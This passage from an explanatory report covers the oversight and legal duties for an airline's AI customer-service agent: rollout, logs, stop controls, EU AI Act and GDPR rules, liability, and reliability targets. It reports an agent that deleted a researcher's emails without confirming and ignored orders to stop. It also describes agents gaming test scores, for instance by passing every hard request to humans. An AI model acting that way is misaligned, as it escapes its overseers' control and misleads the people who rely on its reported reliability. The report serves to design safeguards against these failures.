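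If the agent fails on 5% of requests, letting it handle only 1% of them in the first week harms about five customers instead of 500, and there is a 99% chance of at least one failure for the clerk to find. All these bounds assume a careful clerk. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of failures, three weeks at 1% in which the clerk finds no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

The airline can also release the agent in stages by type of action, using Debnath's criteria of whether an action can be undone, whether the agent has all the information it needs, and whether the task is predictable. Baggage questions would come first and seat changes later. Refunds for illness might always stay at the assisting stage. A new model version or a rewritten set of instructions should go back to shadow running.

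### Logs and a stop control

The airline needs logs to find the other customers affected by an error, although logs don't prevent the error itself. For each request, the scaffold should record the customer's words, every tool call with its inputs and result, the versions of the model and the rulebook, and the name of anyone who approved a step. When a customer reports a wrong storm refund, staff can then search for every refund paid under the same rule. The agent should not have permission to edit these records.

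A stop control ends a failure that is already under way. It has to work on the software around the agent, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. At the airline, the control should cancel the agent's access to the booking and payment systems. Any clerk on duty should be able to use it, since the agent would keep handling about 60 requests an hour while staff looked for a manager.

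Stopping everything would leave thousands of customers without an answer, so staff may hesitate to do it. A second setting that removes only the agent's tools for making changes would let it keep answering questions while people investigate. The airline should practise using both settings before launch and check what happens to a customer if the agent has cancelled their old flight but hasn't yet booked the new one.

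## What laws, courts and standards demand

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, requires safeguards similar to the airline's logs, stop control and clerks who can overrule the agent, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An ordinary customer service agent usually isn't one. An airline with European customers has to worry more about data protection law, the older law on misleading customers, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

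The Act puts some duties on providers and others on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An airline that builds an agent on another company's model and gives it the airline's name is probably both.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the annex's areas, including recruitment and staff management, credit, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, and keeps that product safe.

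Answering baggage questions and changing bookings fall under neither heading. Even in the credit area, a system used only for customer service is not high-risk, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. If the airline used the same model to choose cabin crew from job applications, the high-risk rules would cover that use. They would also cover a European version of Luna, the AI shop manager that scheduled and dismissed staff.

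Human review has little effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't take it out of the high-risk class. By the same reasoning, removing every clerk from an airline's refund process doesn't move the airline's AI agent into that class. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it doesn't materially influence the decision, but the Act has no general category for AI that acts without human review.

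### What the high-risk rules require

| Duty | Systems covered | Who must comply | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | High-risk | Provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | High-risk | Provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Supervision in use (Article 26) | High-risk | Deployer | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Telling people they face a machine (Article 50) | Those that interact directly with people | Provider | Since August 2026 |

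*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including with inputs designed to make the model err. This seems to cover prompt injection. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the expected level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so what counts as appropriate should rise as models improve.

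According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that human overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, override it and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. Oversight has to match the system's risks and autonomy. For automation bias, the article requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, which is a weak remedy given how often reviewers in experiments approved bad actions.

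Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must each verify the match, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, the article appears to allow a person "on the loop", who watches without approving each step. A high-risk agent that nobody watches would be hard to reconcile with the article.

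The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the company using the system. The company must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

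None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Legal 500 warns companies not to expect more time, because the new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

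A high-risk system already in service on those dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An old recruitment program could stay exempt for years. Agents are less likely to stay exempt for long, because companies replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model might well count as a significant change.

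### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers the airline. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets four conditions for the duty to inform people: the system must count as AI, hold a real two-way exchange, communicate directly, and do so with human beings. The rule does not cover a program that only sends automated responses. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

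The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. No notice is needed if it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine, but this exception is narrow under the guidelines. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the average person in the audience must have "almost no doubt left". According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, calling the bot an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a notice buried in the terms and conditions. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would also need to state that it is an AI.

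Agents must also disclose whom they act for. DLA Piper (2026) lists bookings, correspondence, contracts and purchases as examples. If the airline's agent wrote to a hotel to find rooms for stranded passengers, it would have to tell the receptionist that it was an AI acting for the airline. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it might be doing so.

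These details come from guidelines that don't bind courts. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines take formal effect only once every language version is ready, although the duty in Article 50 already applies.

A disclosure warns the customer to be careful but doesn't make the answer more accurate. Another duty that applies to every AI system is similarly modest. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among the staff who operate their systems, but since the July amendments they must only take measures to support it.

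### Decisions made solely by a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to regulating unattended operation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 has applied since 2018 to any system that handles personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk.

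Companies can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Cancellations may be decisions of this kind, but baggage answers aren't. European data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, and a refused refund might also qualify if the customer was entitled to it. The airline could probably argue that it needs automatic decisions to handle 10,000 requests a week, though a regulator might reply that clerks handled them before. Refunds for illness are harder to automate lawfully because a doctor's certificate contains health data. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under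 a law that serves a substantial public interest, which is another reason to send those refunds to a clerk.

Having a clerk approve everything would not avoid the EU's rule on solely automated decisions. Guidance from data protection authorities requires the person reviewing a decision to have the authority to change it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

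### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A language model has no legal personality, so a customer can't sue it and a company can't shift the blame to it. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to do so. California has gone further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

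How much the agent's reliability matters in court depends on the type of claim. In a negligence claim, records of thorough testing and a low error rate would help the airline's defence, because the customer has to prove carelessness. They would help much less in a contract claim. If the agent tells a customer before she buys that her ticket is refundable, that promise may become part of the contract, and the airline could not then defend itself by showing that the agent gets such questions right 99.9% of the time.

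Consumer law can be equally strict. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company, UPC, could have engaged in a misleading commercial practice by giving one customer the wrong end date for his billing period, even though the error was unintentional and affected only him. An airline that gives one wrong refund answer in 100,000 may therefore still have misled the customer who received it under consumer law. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

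Courts have been more lenient with the makers of general chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed it. This was a defamation case, so its reasoning doesn't transfer directly to a customer who was misled. But it suggests that the kind of chatbot matters, because people have much better reason to trust what an airline's bot says about that airline's rules than what a general chatbot says.

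An AI agent's purchases usually bind whoever deployed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If the airline's agent orders 500 hotel rooms instead of 50, the airline probably has to pay for them or negotiate. But an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can get out of the transaction if the agent offered no chance to correct the mistake and the person reports it promptly.

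Courts can also uphold a bargain that looks absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades. It judged whether the winning side knew of the mistake by what its programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. This test worked because the program followed fixed rules. It is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine if a language model had made the trades, since nobody writes its decisions in advance.

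The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. It could cover someone harmed because a health chatbot told them to wait during a severe asthma attack, but it won't cover an airline customer who only loses a fare.

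### What governments advise

Government guidance on agents is more specific about preparation, but most of it is voluntary. Singapore's framework, whose four levels of oversight appeared earlier, has four parts. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists them as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. For the airline, the first part would mean deciding before launch which tools the agent gets and which refunds it may never pay. Organisations don't have to follow the framework, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

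In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It dates from 2023, before agents were common, but its recommendations apply well to them. Before deployment, a company should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, document where its test results may not apply, and show that the remaining risk is within the tolerance the company has set for itself. In February 2026, NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' security and on how they prove their identity.

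State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to the developers of the most powerful models. They don't cover businesses that only use those models, and they don't set accuracy standards for a chatbot's answers or an agent's refunds.

British regulators mostly apply existing law to agents. Kate Jones heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance. In a speech at a London conference in September 2026, reported by Mondaq, she compared an agent to a new employee who starts as an apprentice with narrow tasks and has everything checked. She argued that no company would hire thousands of people, give them access to customers and purchasing authority, and think about supervision afterwards. Her speech was not formal guidance. The comparison supports launching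 agents gradually, but it leaves out the risk that agents, unlike new employees, will all make the same mistake.

### Where other industries set numbers

Aviation has a much more precise target. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which regulators derived from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that about 100 types of failure could destroy an airliner, so each type may happen at most once per billion hours.

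The airline can set targets for its agent in the same way. Suppose the agent handles 520,000 requests a year, and the airline will tolerate its mistakes stranding one passenger a year. If ten kinds of mistake could strand someone, each may occur only once in 5.2 million requests. By the 3/n rule, showing that even one kind is this rare would take about 15.6 million trials without a failure, or 30 years of traffic.

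Aviation has the same difficulty with software, so regulators ask for evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and tested a flight program, rather than proof that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The demands are strictest where a fault could destroy the aircraft. Engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which they can't do for a language model.

Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, or SILs, from the international standard IEC 61508. A level applies to one protective function, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high. The table shows the permitted rates of dangerous failure for functions needed at most about once a year and for those that work continuously.

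| Level | Failures when needed | Failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of its range.)

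These levels rate the safety valve, not the chemical process it guards. An airline could similarly rate the safeguard around an AI agent. Suppose the agent might try to cancel a whole flight's bookings once a year, and the airline wants this to succeed less than once in 1,000 years. The rule in the booking software that blocks mass cancellations must then fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, which corresponds to SIL 3. Engineers have a realistic chance of showing that for a short piece of ordinary code, without knowing how accurate the agent is on anything else.

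### Whether AI rules should set a minimum

Neither the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR sets a minimum accuracy for any system, and the Singapore and NIST frameworks let each company choose its own. The closest thing to a numerical requirement is Article 15 of the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard it is to turn Article 15's wording into measurements, to help the people who write the standards and benchmarks.

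Supporters of a minimum can point out that "appropriate" lets a company choose a standard its product already meets. Customers can't compare airlines' bots before they need one, so competition won't necessarily raise the standard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full service, much as an aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers. They also argue that reliability scores could give regulators auditable criteria.

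Numerical thresholds have worked for at least one AI system that runs without review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Thresholds set before its trial required the software to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87% and 91%. But IDx-DR is not a language model. It answers one question about one kind of image, and its answers can be compared with experts' readings.

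Customer service involves many kinds of request, and this is the main argument against a general minimum accuracy. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for questions about baggage allowances but far too high for cancellations. A single score for both would depend on how many of each the test included, which would make it easy to manipulate. If an agent fails 50 of 1,000 test requests, it scores 95%. If the test adds 4,000 easy questions that the agent always gets right, it scores 99%, though it still fails the same 50 requests. If the test ignores transfers, an agent can also raise its score by transferring every difficult request to a human.

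Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and treat a pass as enough reason to deploy. They found faulty tasks and leaked answers in their own tests, and a legal minimum would give companies a much stronger reason to exploit such weaknesses.

These objections are convincing against a single pass mark for all agents, but much weaker against limits for particular actions. A regulator could require that refunds match the fare paid in all but one case in 10,000, and check this against payment records that the agent can't edit. Secret test questions and random samples of live requests would make the tests harder to game. For open-ended answers, regulators could extend the Article 15 duty to declare accuracy so that it covers ordinary customer service agents. They could also require companies to publish the number and mix of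 tests as well as the score, so that an airline that advertised 99% accuracy could be held to it.
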